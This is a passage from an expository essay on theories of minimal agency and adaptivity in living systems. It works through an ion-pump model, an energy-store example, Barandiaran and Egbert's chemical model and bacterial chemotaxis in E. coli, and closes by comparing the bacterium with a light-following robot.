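Individuality comes from the network, since only the processes that sustain one another belong to S. Norms come from the ways the network can break down. Asymmetry comes from the modulation, which the organization of S guides toward keeping S going.

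Some of the wording is loose. The clause about E would leave the sun out of a plant's environment, because no plant affects the sun. The clause about the network resembles closure but applies to processes, not constraints. The water cycle seems to satisfy this clause, since each stage would stop without the rest, so the requirement of adaptive modulation has to exclude it. Clouds alter how much sunlight reaches the sea, but their shade reduces the evaporation that forms them, so this hardly counts as self-maintenance.

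The clause about helping to maintain S also makes better sense if it concerns what modulations of a given kind usually do for the system. Someone who dives into water that turns out to be too shallow has acted, although the dive did nothing to maintain her. If only helpful modulations were adaptive, an agent could never act and fail, and normativity was supposed to allow for such failures.

Who acts can also depend on what counts as S. *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell* (Militello, 2019) discusses *Mixotricha paradoxa*, a single-celled organism that has four flagella of its own but moves by means of bacteria attached to its surface. It cannot move when starvation or antibiotics remove or disable the bacteria. If S is the larger cell alone, something else moves it, as with the kitten, but if S includes the bacteria, it moves itself. The partners also seem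 to need each other for other vital functions, so the network clause favours including the bacteria in S.

Barandiaran and colleagues deliberately leave open what the processes are. They may be chemical reactions, organs, large-scale patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. A living thing is an agent when conditions call for it to regulate its interactions, but an agent does not have to be alive. It must have an identity that is at risk at the relevant level, and its interactions must compensate for departures from a norm that arises within it. The threat to its identity may be indirect, such as an imbalance that would lead to worse trouble if the system did nothing.

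A dive for pleasure does little for the diver's metabolism, but it may maintain her skill and her habit of diving. Under this broad definition, the dive can count as agency if the habit is itself a self-sustaining network of processes. The definition still excludes a system that only satisfies norms set from outside. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of optimizing an externally fixed function, and they do not think such a system should serve as a model of agency.

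### An ion pump as the borderline case

Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno proposed active ion transport as one of the simplest examples of a cell regulating its exchanges. Whether it counts as an action depends on how the pump works and on which version of the theory one applies. Take a simplified cell with a single kind of ion:

dc/dt = ℓ(e − c) − k

Here c is the ion's concentration inside the cell and e is its concentration outside. The constant ℓ measures how leaky the membrane is, and k is the rate at which the pumps lower c. The pond is so large that e stays at 100 units. With no pumps, c rises to 100. If ℓ is 0.1 per minute and k is 8 units per minute, c settles at 20, because at that concentration the leak raises c as fast as the pumps lower it.

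Suppose the membrane becomes twice as leaky. If the pumps keep working at the same rate, c settles at 60. To bring it back down to 20, the cell has to raise k to 16, either by running its pumps faster or by adding more of them.

On the energy account, the cell acts in both situations because it does work against a gradient. On the modulation account, pumping at a fixed rate is only part of the coupling between the cell and the pond. The cell modulates that coupling when it changes k in response to its own state, so that Δk = H_T(c). Barandiaran and colleagues' example of ion pumping fits the adjustable pump, since they describe a cell that regulates its internal concentrations by modulating the permeability of its membrane. The choice of T also matters, because a cell whose pumps run at a fixed rate had to build them, and it changed k over the time this took.

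Whether something is a parameter or a variable is often the modeller's choice, a further difficulty that Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge in general terms. Suppose that the cell adjusts its pumps by the rule dk/dt = r(c − 20), where r is a positive constant. One modeller may call k a parameter that the cell modulates. If another lists k beside c as part of the cell's state, nothing in Q changes, although the cell behaves the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that some constraints are hard to treat as state variables. The ground under the diver is an example, because it can hold her up but cannot hold her down, and its support ends when she leaves it. The parameter k has no such feature, so a modeller can still treat it as a state variable.

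Montévil and Mossio's account may help here, because it counts the pump as a constraint whatever symbol the modeller uses for its rate. This is a reason to treat the number of pumps as part of Q, though it does not cover every way of changing k. Barandiaran and colleagues want a definition that somebody could apply almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables, to identify the system and its norms and determine whether it acts. They admit that theirs is not yet complete.

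### Stricter versions of the dependence

In Moreno and Mossio's book, the organization that supports an interaction is the closure of constraints in a living system. This organization must enable the interaction, and the interaction must help maintain it. Militello describes how metabolism and interaction depend on each other. Metabolism needs nutrients, which an organism obtains only by interacting with its surroundings. Interaction needs the energy that metabolism supplies, as well as regulatory mechanisms that fit the organism's behaviour to its environment.

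Even a pump that runs at a fixed rate seems to meet this two-way requirement, since the cell makes and powers the pump, and the pump keeps the cell from bursting. The stricter view explains more clearly than the 2009 definition where a cell's norms come from, but it has more trouble accounting for human activities such as the dive for pleasure. The dive depends on the diver's metabolism, but a defender of the stricter view must either show that it also helps maintain her body, for example as exercise, or accept that human purposes can go beyond self-maintenance.

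*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, 2024) quotes Moreno's description of interactive processes as "a subset of constitutive processes". In his account, the whole autonomous organization generates interactive processes, and they help to maintain it by managing its relations with the environment. If interactive processes are a subset, they cannot exist without constitutive processes.

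*On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (Moreno, 2018) distinguishes the simplest agent as we know it from the simplest agent "as-it-should-be", meaning the simplest that could exist, whether natural or synthetic. Moreno argues that even someone who wants to build the latter has to study how living things produced agents. Militello reports that Moreno's minimal agent consists of a metabolic network that produces the system and a regulatory subsystem whose activity is partly independent of that network. The subsystem detects conditions in the surroundings and, in response, modulates the processes that act on those surroundings, which benefits the agent. The agent must also be able to evaluate successive situations and determine which possibility is functional at each moment.

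A fixed-rate pump does not meet this standard, because it detects nothing. The adjustable pump may not meet it either, because it responds to the concentration inside the cell and mostly changes the inside too, since the few ions it moves do not noticeably change the surrounding pond. It comes closer to what *Biological regulation* (Bich, Mossio and colleagues, 2015) calls regulation, which is second-order control, where a dedicated subsystem acts on the basic processes that produce and maintain the organism. A cell with a separate mechanism for sensing ions and controlling its pumps could regulate itself in this sense without yet being a minimal agent in Moreno's sense.

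| Version | What an interaction needs | What it must contribute | Fixed-rate pump | Adjustable pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | a self-sustaining network of any kind | upkeep of some of the network's processes | no, except while the cell builds it | yes |
| Moreno and Mossio's book | a living system with closure of constraints | upkeep of that same system | apparently yes | yes |
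| Moreno | a metabolism and a partly independent regulatory subsystem | changes to the surroundings that benefit the system | no | doubtful |

Bich and colleagues hold that regulation requires a dedicated subsystem, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues hold that it must emerge from the system as a whole and not from a part that serves as its central controller. On the second view, a part that follows a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the system is in, acts on the system as an outside constraint would. A pacemaker that keeps to a rate a doctor has set would be an example. The two views may be compatible if the organism builds and maintains the subsystem and the subsystem's activity remains sensitive to the state of the whole. Reflexes are a harder case because they can work independently of most of the body and still protect it. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of reflexes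 open.

Rosslenbroich and colleagues think agency is already present in a cell's internal activity, and that all these versions place it too far outward, in exchanges with the environment. When a cell's membrane begins to stiffen, the cell keeps it fluid by adding more lipids with unsaturated fatty acids, and when the membrane becomes too fluid, the cell adds more with saturated ones. Moreno would class this as constitutive and not as agency, but Rosslenbroich and colleagues see in it the same self-generated activity as in swimming or feeding.

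The ion pump gives their view some support, because it sits in the membrane and serves both the cell's upkeep and its exchanges with the environment. But if all of a cell's self-maintenance is agency, the word no longer distinguishes repairing a membrane from searching for food. An organism that only repairs its membrane can survive while its surroundings stay favourable, but it cannot respond when they change.

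## Adaptivity: how a system acts on the limits of its survival

A change in the surroundings endangers an organism if it threatens to push certain quantities beyond the limits within which the organism can survive. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), called these quantities essential variables. Di Paolo (2006) lists body temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake as examples in lecture slides. Each limit is a viability boundary, beyond which the system's organization breaks down.

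In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) used a mouse to explain survival as a case of stability. Suppose we list every state in which the mouse is alive. These are the states in which its essential variables are within physiological limits. If the mouse is skilled enough to always survive a certain event, that event can only take it from one state on the list to another. A set of states is stable under an operation that never leads out of it, so the set of living states is stable under that event. Di Paolo similarly defines adaptive behaviour as behaviour that helps to keep the essential variables within viable limits.

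A living thing must act to remain stable, unlike a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which stays there without doing anything. Barandiaran and Moreno point out that in a far-from-equilibrium system at least one essential variable drifts toward its boundary on its own, as an animal's energy reserves do between meals. Internal adjustments cannot reverse every such drift. A starving animal can slow its metabolism, but it needs food from outside to refill its reserves.

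### Detecting a dangerous tendency

In 2005, Di Paolo proposed a definition of adaptivity that takes this drift into account. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to the environment. When those states come close enough to the viability boundary, it does two things:

1. It distinguishes tendencies toward the boundary from tendencies away from it, and acts on them accordingly.
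2. It reverses or weakens the tendencies toward the boundary, so that it does not arrive there still heading outward.

Di Paolo holds that autopoiesis alone does not provide this capacity. Two cells could have the same chemistry, one with ample energy and the other a minute from death. Both would still be producing their components and membranes, so they would be equally autopoietic. A biologist could see that the second cell was in trouble, but if that cell cannot detect its decline, it will carry on as before until it falls apart. As Barandiaran and Moreno report the argument, the difference between self-maintenance and disintegration exists in such a system but is not yet accessible to it.

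Maturana and Varela described how a system compensates for perturbations. Barandiaran and Moreno interpret this compensation as structural stability, meaning that the system stays close to its previous state after a small disturbance. This gives the system a margin of safety but no way to detect how much of that margin is left. Barandiaran and Moreno agree with Di Paolo that some properties attributed to autopoietic systems presuppose adaptivity.

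Adaptivity also takes time. Di Paolo, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote, divides an action into phases: the system senses a harmful tendency, its adaptive mechanism starts, the tendency reverses, and the mechanism switches off. A disturbance must take long enough to cause damage for all this to happen first.

### A store that runs down

Suppose an organism in a poor patch has a full store of 10 units of energy. It loses 0.5 units a minute and dies when the store reaches 0, so it can last 20 minutes there. A rich patch is 3 minutes away, and moving uses 1 unit a minute in total, so the trip takes 3 units.

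| Units left on departure | Minutes spent in the poor patch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | it arrives with 1 unit |
| 3 | 14 | it reaches 0 just as it arrives, and dies |
| 2 | 16 | it dies a minute short of the rich patch |

The organism that leaves at 2 units regulates itself, because it detects that its store is low and responds in a way that would save it if the rich patch were a minute away. But moving doubles its rate of loss, and it dies two minutes sooner than it would have by staying. Its metabolism requires the store to stay above 0. If such a requirement is a norm, which some philosophers dispute, then leaving was a mistake by the organism's own norm.

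The example also shows why Di Paolo's definition concerns tendencies as well as states. If the organism left any patch whenever its store was at 4 units or below, it would reach the rich patch with 1 unit and immediately leave again. To stay, it has to respond to the fact that its store has begun to rise. But the tendency has to be judged over the whole trip rather than minute by minute, because even the successful trip makes the store fall twice as fast at first, before it recovers.

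Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, object that the definition does not specify how close to the boundary is "sufficiently close", or how to measure a tendency. In the example, how close is sufficiently close depends on how far away the rich patch is and how many units the trip uses. If the patch were 4 minutes away, leaving at 4 units would be too late. No single distance from the boundary could suit every environment, so a general definition may have to be vague here, but anyone who wants to measure adaptivity has to choose a number.

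For cases like the late departure, Barandiaran and Moreno distinguish regulation from normative regulation. Regulation actively corrects disturbances according to any goal state or rule. An organism that reliably held its temperature at 42 °C would be regulating it even if that temperature harmed the organism. Regulation is normative only when it conforms to what the organism's own organization requires. Barandiaran and Egbert use an imaginary cell to illustrate where such a requirement could come from. Above 57 °C, the cell's reactions produce waste faster than the waste can escape, and the cell bursts. A cell with different reactions would have a different limit. A mechanism that steered this cell toward 60 °C would regulate its temperature, but not normatively, because the cell would burst.

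### Why the regulator has to be partly separate

Barandiaran and Moreno hold that an adaptive system, like Moreno's minimal agent, needs a regulatory subsystem partly independent of, or decoupled from, the processes it regulates. In the simplest self-maintaining systems, the reactions that compensate for a disturbance are the same ones that build the system. They argue that such reactions alone cannot distinguish between two courses that are both viable for now but lead to different futures, because whatever makes the distinction must have different dynamics from what it distinguishes and acts on.

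The organism with the store, for example, would move most when the store was full and least when it was nearly empty if its motor simply ran faster the more energy the store supplied. That is the reverse of what it needs. Some mechanism has to start the motor as the store falls, and that mechanism must still respond to the store, so the decoupling can only be partial. But the mechanism may not have to be a whole subsystem. If a product of metabolism blocked the motor directly, the motor would start when the product ran low. Barandiaran and Moreno could reply that the motor and the chemistry that blocks it would then be the partly decoupled subsystem.

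Genes are one way cells achieve this separation. A cell can switch a gene on or off without using it up in metabolism, and different combinations of active genes lead to different chemical pathways. Barandiaran and Moreno find it hard to imagine how a control mechanism could have come to match a system's metabolic needs without natural selection. Structurally stable systems, however, could have appeared before the genetic code.

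Barandiaran and Moreno use a simplified bacterium, *Buchnera aphidicola*, to show how little adaptivity a living thing can have. It lives inside certain insects, in an organ where conditions hardly change and the energy and chemicals it needs are always available. *Buchnera* produces and maintains itself, but its adaptive mechanisms have largely degenerated. They classify it as living but neither adaptive nor an agent. They also write that all present-day organisms are adaptive, so it is safer to say that *Buchnera* has almost no adaptivity. Constitutive autonomy can therefore exist with very little interactive autonomy, at least when another organism keeps the surroundings steady.

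The lac operon of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is their example of adaptivity without agency. The operon is a group of genes for using lactose, the sugar in milk. Normally a repressor protein blocks these genes. Lactose unblocks them by binding to the repressor and changing its shape, but the cell still reads them slowly. If glucose, the cell's usual fuel, is missing, an activator speeds up the reading.

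| | Glucose present | Glucose absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Lactose absent** | genes blocked | genes blocked |
| **Lactose present** | cell reads genes slowly | cell reads genes quickly |

This is adaptive because the cell changes its own metabolism when its usual fuel runs short. Barandiaran and Moreno do not count it as agency, because the changes are mainly internal. They contrast it with a plant that, in a contest with a fungus, secretes chemicals and detects the chemicals around it. The plant's actions change its surroundings, and those changes guide what it does next.

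The case is less clear than they suggest, because one of the operon's proteins is a permease, which carries lactose through the membrane into the cell. By making more permease, the cell changes its exchange with the environment in a way that helps it maintain itself. This seems to be enough for agency under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. Barandiaran and Moreno can still exclude this case, because they require an organism's effects on its surroundings to feed back into its next action, and one cell's uptake hardly changes the lactose around it.

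### Whether a part can regulate on behalf of the whole

Requiring a regulatory subsystem seems to conflict with Barandiaran and colleagues' objection to central controllers that follow a fixed norm. They think this objection is probably a matter of logical necessity.

Suppose the organism with the store has a regulator that always triggers departure at 4 units. The organism then grows heavier, and moving uses 1.5 units a minute. The trip now takes 4.5 units, so leaving at 4 kills the organism, even though the regulator works as before. A regulator that also responded to how fast moving uses up the store could trigger departure at 5 units, and the organism would survive.

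This is a good reason to want a regulator that responds to the rest of the system, but not to reject dedicated regulators. Barandiaran and colleagues describe their example of an agent, the swimming bacterium, as having a specialized subsystem for sensing and moving, which its metabolism modulates. *Behavioral Adaptive Autonomy* (Barandiaran, 2004) had already combined a dedicated regulator with responsiveness to the rest of the system. It rejected a central processor but described a nervous system with its own dynamics that evaluates its dealings with the environment through signals from the essential variables. Barandiaran and Moreno define active processes as those that the system as a whole triggers. Barandiaran is an author of all three papers, so he probably did not intend them to conflict.

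The two demands are compatible because one concerns the regulator's activity and the other concerns its standard. Barandiaran and Moreno want the activity to be partly independent, so that it can change while the basic metabolism stays the same. Barandiaran and colleagues object to a standard that is independent of the organism's condition. A regulator can have partly independent activity and still adjust its standard as the organism's needs change.

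But "logical necessity" is too strong. A regulator fixed at 4 units serves the organism well as long as the distance and the amount it uses up in travel stay the same. The lac operon also follows a rule that evolution has largely fixed, and Barandiaran and Moreno count it as adaptive. It seems better to treat sensitivity to the whole as a matter of degree, with fixed rules working over a narrower range of conditions.

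### A model in which chemistry sets the norm

Barandiaran and Egbert built a model of how a system's chemistry could establish norms and its behaviour could follow them. In some earlier models, the modeller imposed the viability limits and studied behaviour within them. In others, the limits came from a simulated metabolism, but the system had no behaviour. Some models, including their own, had connected metabolism and behaviour, but the limits were crude, such as the bursting of a membrane or the complete loss of catalysts.

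Their model has two variables. [F] is the concentration of food. [A] is the concentration of autocatalysts, chemicals that help to make more of themselves, and it stands for the cell's whole metabolism. The reactions are:

- 2A + F ⇌ 3A
- A → waste

The concentration of A changes at the rate

d[A]/dt = −k_b[A]³/6 + k_f[F][A]²/2 − k_d[A]

The three terms represent the backward reaction, the forward reaction and A's decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set k_b to 0.45 and both k_f and k_d to 1.

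If [F] stays at 1.4, there are three values at which [A] remains constant: 0, 1.76 and 7.57. The middle one is unstable. A cell that starts just above it grows until [A] reaches 7.57, while a cell that starts just below it declines to 0 and dies. The viability boundary is therefore at 1.76, even though a cell at 1.7 still has a working metabolism. As [F] falls, the two upper values approach each other, and they meet when

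[F] = (2/k_f)√(2k_b k_d/3) ≈ 1.095

Below this concentration of food, no amount of A can sustain itself.

Barandiaran and Egbert use the model to divide the possible conditions of a living cell into regions:

| Region | What happens to the cell |
|---|---|
| Viable | it survives if the food concentration stays the same |
| Precarious | it dies if the food concentration stays the same, but more food could save it |
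| Terminal | it dies whatever happens outside, for example because food cannot cross the membrane fast enough |
| Adaptive | part of the precarious region, where the cell's own behaviour can save it |
| Futile | part of the precarious region, where its behaviour cannot save it |

A cell that crosses this viability boundary can return, and its failure can be more or less serious. For each point in the precarious region, Barandiaran and Egbert calculate the smallest constant increase in [F] that would make the cell viable again in time. They call these values the normative field. A cell with plenty of A and little food needs only a small increase because it declines slowly, while a cell with little of either needs a large one. Behaviour follows the norm if its effects correlate positively with this field.

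They then let the cell move around a space with the most food at its centre. It imitated bacterial chemotaxis by swimming straight while the food concentration rose and turning at random when it fell, with occasional errors. Of the three cells whose paths they show, one started in the precarious region, strayed from the norm twice and survived. Another first moved slightly the wrong way and turned toward the food too late to survive. This cell was following the norm when it died, which a simple test of survival would not detect.

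In a simplified version, the cell always headed directly for the food, and it survived from a wider range of starting conditions than a cell that stayed still. For example, a cell that starts with [F] at 1 and [A] at 5 would die if it stayed still. In the equations, if it moves at the speed the model assumes, [A] falls to about 4.4 and then recovers. A cell that starts with [A] at 1 cannot survive, because even the food at the centre, where [F] is 2, could not sustain it.

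Barandiaran and Egbert chose reactions that would give two stable states, so the existence of a viability boundary was built into the model. The model adds a way to calculate where the boundary lies and how far a cell is from safety. They stress that the norm does not cause anything. It is a fact about how the cell would fare under various conditions, and no mechanism in the cell contains or enforces it.

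Barandiaran and Egbert also acknowledge that the behaviour remains disconnected from the metabolism that sets the norm. The cell responds to changes in [F] but never to [A], so it swims toward food in the same way whether it is thriving or close to death. This works because more food is always better in the model. If too much food could burst the cell, it would still swim toward food. They doubt that a system so insensitive to its own norms is fully an agent.

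## Bacterial chemotaxis as the standard example of minimal agency

Barandiaran and Egbert based their cell's swimming on that of real bacteria. Chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria toward some chemicals and away from others, is the usual example of minimal agency in writing about autonomy, and Bickhard also uses it in his theory of representation. Biologists understand it best in *Escherichia coli*. For decades, most of them thought that *E. coli*, like the modelled cell, steered without regard to the state of its metabolism, because it seemed to respond only to chemicals outside the cell. If they were right, the standard example of an agent does not adjust its movement to its own needs.

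### How *E. coli* climbs a gradient

*E. coli* swims by turning its flagella, long helical filaments that each have a rotary motor at the base. According to *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis*, a cell typically has between one and eight flagella, which turn at about 100 revolutions per second. Protons flowing across the membrane power the motors, and metabolism maintains the electrical and chemical gradient that drives the protons. When all the flagella turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a nearly straight run. When any of them turns clockwise, it leaves the bundle and the cell tumbles, which points it in a roughly random new direction.

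In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published the first three-dimensional tracking study of these movements, following one cell at a time. Taute, Gude and colleagues (2015) tracked dozens at once and recorded 2,551 swimming cells of the same strain in *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope*.

| | Earlier figure | Taute and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mean run | about 1 second | 0.64 seconds |
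| Mean tumble | about 0.1 seconds | 0.19 seconds |
| Mean change of direction | 68° | 57° |
| Mean speed | 14 micrometres per second | 40 micrometres per second |

Taute and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to the liquids in which the cells grew and swam. They add that the older method could not keep up with the fastest cells.

*Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains that a bacterium is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends while it swims, so it compares concentrations over time. If the concentration of an attractant is rising, the cell delays its next tumble. Suppose a cell can swim only left or right, at 20 micrometres per second, and the attractant increases to the right. Its runs last 2 seconds to the right and 1 second to the left, and after each tumble it is equally likely to go either way. One run in each direction takes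 3 seconds in total and leaves the cell 20 micrometres further right, so on average it climbs the gradient at nearly 7 micrometres per second, even though its tumbles favour neither direction.

The signal passes from the receptor to the motor in four steps:

1. The attractant binds to the outer part of a receptor in the cell's membrane.
2. The receptor changes shape, which makes an enzyme at its inner end, CheA, less active.
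3. CheA attaches fewer phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY.
4. CheY with a phosphate group binds to the motor and promotes tumbling, so when there is less of it the run lasts longer.

CheY drifts from the receptors to the motors, which is quick enough in a cell this small, though not in a large body.

These steps alone would register only how much attractant is present. A cell in uniformly rich surroundings would keep running with few tumbles and could not detect whether conditions were improving. *E. coli* solves this problem by methylation. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to certain sites on the receptor, and CheB removes them. Methyl groups make the receptor more active and so offset the effect of the attractant. Krembel, Colin and Sourjik (2015), in *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, describe the result as a short-term memory. Methylation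 lags a few seconds behind the concentration, so it provides a record of the recent past against which the attractant now bound to the receptor can be compared. The run continues while the concentration rises because methylation has not caught up. Once the concentration levels off, methylation catches up and the cell tumbles at its usual rate again.

A memory of a few seconds suits a cell of this size. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* reports that random collisions with water molecules can turn a swimming cell by as much as 90° in 10 seconds. A concentration the cell sensed much earlier would therefore be a poor guide to whether its current direction is good.

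Krembel and colleagues tested how much the methylation sites matter by making all 16 versions of the receptor Tar that result from disabling some, all or none of its four sites. With all four sites, cells responded to an attractant across a nearly ten-thousandfold range of concentrations, and each site contributed slightly less than a factor of ten on average. In a soft gel with a gradient of attractant, colonies with all four sites spread about twice as far up the gradient as down it, while colonies with none spread equally in both directions. Disabling the sites also made the receptor less sensitive, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of losing memory.

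Adaptation is more complete for some attractants than for others. *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* reports that run times stayed the same over a more than thousandfold range of concentrations of the amino acid aspartate, but about doubled at high concentrations of serine, another amino acid.

Krembel and colleagues used MeAsp as the attractant in their gel. *E. coli* cannot metabolize this modified form of aspartate, so a cell that swims toward it gets no food from it. The researchers chose it for a practical reason: a colony that consumes its attractant creates its own gradient, which makes it harder to separate the effects of chemotaxis from those of metabolism.

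### Adler's experiments

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler published experiments on whether *E. coli* swims toward chemicals because it can use them. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, list his main findings:

- Some chemicals that the cells metabolize extensively do not attract them.
- Some chemicals that the cells cannot metabolize do attract them.
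- A chemical goes on attracting cells when another that they can metabolize is present.
- Chemicals with similar structures compete with one another as attractants, but not with chemicals of unrelated structure.
- Some mutants metabolize a chemical but do not swim toward it.

The competition makes sense if similar chemicals bind to the same receptor. The mutants suggest that a cell can lose the ability to detect a chemical and still metabolize it. Adler concluded that extensive metabolism of an attractant "is not required, or sufficient, for chemotaxis". For decades afterwards, most research followed the signal from the receptors to the motors and left metabolism out.

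On this view, chemotaxis is metabolism-independent. Metabolism builds the receptors and motors and powers the swimming, but its current state doesn't influence where the cell goes. A starving cell and a well-fed one in the same gradient would steer the same way. This is awkward for an account of agency based on adaptivity, because adaptivity concerns tendencies in the system's own states, while the classic pathway detects a tendency in the surroundings. Responding to aspartate helps the cell because aspartate is usually food, which is presumably why natural selection favoured the receptor. The cell also responds to a gradient of MeAsp, although it gets no such benefit from doing so.

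Metabolism could still affect swimming, given Adler's results. If a cell can swim toward a chemical without metabolizing it, something other than metabolism must influence its steering, but metabolism could influence it too.

### Taxis that depends on metabolism

Later experiments showed such an influence. In 2001, Gladys Alexandre and Igor Zhulin reviewed work on the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*. According to Egbert and colleagues, the results were nearly the opposite of Adler's.

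| Test | *E. coli* (Adler) | *A. brasilense* (Alexandre and Zhulin) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that the cell cannot metabolize | some attract it | analogues of its usual attractants do not attract it |
| Another usable food is present | attraction continues | attraction to every chemical in the tests stops |
| Separating attraction from metabolism | some mutants metabolize a chemical without swimming toward it | blocking the metabolism of one attractant ends attraction to that one alone |

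*A. brasilense* is attracted more strongly to chemicals that better support its growth. In other bacteria, the link between metabolism and chemotaxis varies. *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* has to metabolize certain sugars before it will swim toward them. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, notes that among the pseudomonads, taxis toward some aromatic compounds appears not to depend on metabolism, while taxis toward methylphenols does.

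Some taxis in *E. coli* also turned out to depend on metabolism. Adler had found that glycerol, which the cells metabolize extensively, does not attract them, but in 1997 Zhulin and colleagues observed taxis toward glycerol at similar concentrations. Evidence also suggests that taxis toward the nutrients proline and succinate depends on metabolism, and *E. coli* swims toward oxygen only if it can use the oxygen. In most of these cases, metabolism seems to act through the usual signalling chain. The electron transport system, the membrane machinery that captures energy from food, affects the activity of CheA.

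Metabolism may also affect the cell's movement more directly. Cells that have lost most of the known signalling machinery still show a limited form of chemotaxis. Fumarate, an intermediate product of metabolism, acts on the switch of the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely. Egbert and colleagues suggest that this could steer the cell without any receptor, but they say nobody has yet tested this experimentally.

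The evidence from cells' growth histories is harder to interpret. Alexandre and Zhulin observed that bacteria respond more strongly to a sugar if they grew on it. The cells might be responding to how well their metabolism can use the sugar, or they might just have made more of the proteins that detect it.

### A simulated bacterium that metabolism steers

Egbert and colleagues simulated bacteria with no receptors or signalling chain to find out how much chemotaxis could do with metabolism alone. They call this case metabolism-based. Each bacterium contained a catalyst that made more of itself by combining an energy-rich chemical with a raw material, leaving a low-energy waste. The catalyst also broke down, so it would disappear if the supplies ran out.

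This chemistry affected movement through a single rule, which made a bacterium more likely to tumble the more catalyst it contained. A bacterium with plenty of catalyst tumbled so often that it stayed where it was, while one with little wandered until it reached a place where it could make more. Egbert and colleagues call this selective stopping. It needs no memory, because the bacterium never compares present conditions with past ones. It also differs from the classic pathway in its effect on tumbling, which improving conditions suppress in the classic pathway but promote here.

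They placed 100 bacteria evenly over a square 200 units on a side and ran six experiments.

| Surroundings | What the bacteria did |
|---|---|
| One patch of energy and raw material | gathered in the patch |
| The same patch, with a different usable pair of chemicals spread everywhere | mostly stayed where they were |
| Two patches of different food, then a chemical that blocked the use of one | gathered in both, then left the one they could no longer use |
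| Food everywhere, then a patch of metabolic poison | moved away from the poison |
| A patch on the right, useful only with an ingredient found on the left | gathered on the right only after picking up the ingredient |
| Two resources that increased in different directions, and a poison | gathered where the combination let their metabolism run well enough |

The second, third and fourth experiments reproduced observations from real bacteria. The last went beyond those observations: the simulated bacteria gathered where the joint effect of both resources and the poison on their metabolism was good enough, rather than where either resource, or the two together, was most concentrated. Egbert and colleagues also describe two imaginary chemicals that are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. Metabolism-based bacteria would respond correctly to the chemicals, alone or together, without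 any adjustment, whereas bacteria that relied on receptors would have to evolve special machinery for this pair.

These results show that the mechanism is possible, which is all Egbert and colleagues claim. They chose the model's constants by hand, partly to produce the behaviour of interest, and did not test how much the results depend on those choices. The food supply never diminished, so the bacteria could not alter their surroundings as a real colony does. Swimming also used no energy. Under the model's rules, a bacterium with no catalyst left would never tumble and would keep swimming in a straight line after its metabolism had ceased, whereas a real *E. coli* stops swimming when it runs out of energy.

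Egbert and colleagues also acknowledge that chemotaxis could have appeared without a catalyst that produced itself. A simpler reaction whose product promoted tumbling would have produced much of the same behaviour. The experiments therefore show what a bacterium gains when the yield of its chemistry affects its swimming, but self-production contributed little to the result.

In later work they found that adding a single reactant could turn selective stopping into gradient climbing. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo argue in *Behavioral metabolution* that a link between metabolism and behaviour lets a cell evaluate a new situation as it happens, for example when it meets a compound that activates a new metabolic pathway.

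Whether metabolism-based steering is better than receptors is a separate question, and Egbert's 2013 model suggests that neither is best alone. The model is similar to the one he made with Barandiaran, in which more food was always better, but here a cell bursts if its metabolism grows too large. He compared four rules for raising or lowering the concentration of food around the cell:

- The sensor rule keeps the food at a fixed concentration, whatever the state of the metabolism.
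- The level rule raises the food when the cell has too little metabolic product and lowers it when the cell has too much.
- The change rule raises the food when the amount of product is falling and lowers it when the amount is rising.
- The switching rule uses the change rule when there is little product and the sensor rule when there is plenty.

The two simpler rules fail when the cell starts with very little product but more food around it than the sensor rule's target. Under the sensor rule, the cell lowers the food concentration and starves, although a brief increase would have let its metabolism recover. Under the level rule, it raises the food concentration, which helps at first, but it continues until its product nears the target. By then there is too much food to reduce in time, and the cell bursts. Under the change rule, the cell survives because the rate at which product accumulates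 depends on both the food and the metabolism.

The switching rule saved the most cells across all the starting conditions, followed by the change rule, the sensor rule and the level rule. Egbert points out that the last two could be in a different order in another model. The switching rule also had six adjustable parameters, while the others had two each. Egbert's more general explanation for the failures is that if growth depends on both the food and the state of the metabolism, a cell that responds to only one of them will sometimes do the wrong thing. Receptors also have the advantage of detecting traces of a chemical too small to affect metabolism, which may lead the cell to more of it.

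### A robot with the same control rule

Artificial systems can also follow these rules. *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis* (2025) describes simulated particles that learn chemotaxis, some with a short-term memory and others that sense only the present concentration. *Biomimetic Control Based on a Model of Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* (Tsuji et al., 2010) bases artificial control on a model of the bacterium.

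A small wheeled robot with a battery and a light sensor can follow *E. coli*'s rule, with light in place of aspartate. It drives straight ahead, turns in a random direction every so often, and compares the brightness now with the brightness a few seconds ago. If the light is getting brighter, it waits longer before the next turn.

| | *E. coli* | Robot | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path up a gradient | random walk with longer runs uphill | the same | none |
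| Response to a useless source | swims toward MeAsp | drives toward a lamp that cannot charge it | none |
| Effect of energy supply on steering | some, for certain chemicals | none, unless a programmer adds it | behaviour |
| Power for the motors | its own metabolism | a battery that somebody charges | organization |
| Making and replacing parts | the cell does it | people do it | organization |
| Long failure to find a source | the cell can no longer maintain its parts | the robot stops with its parts intact | organization |

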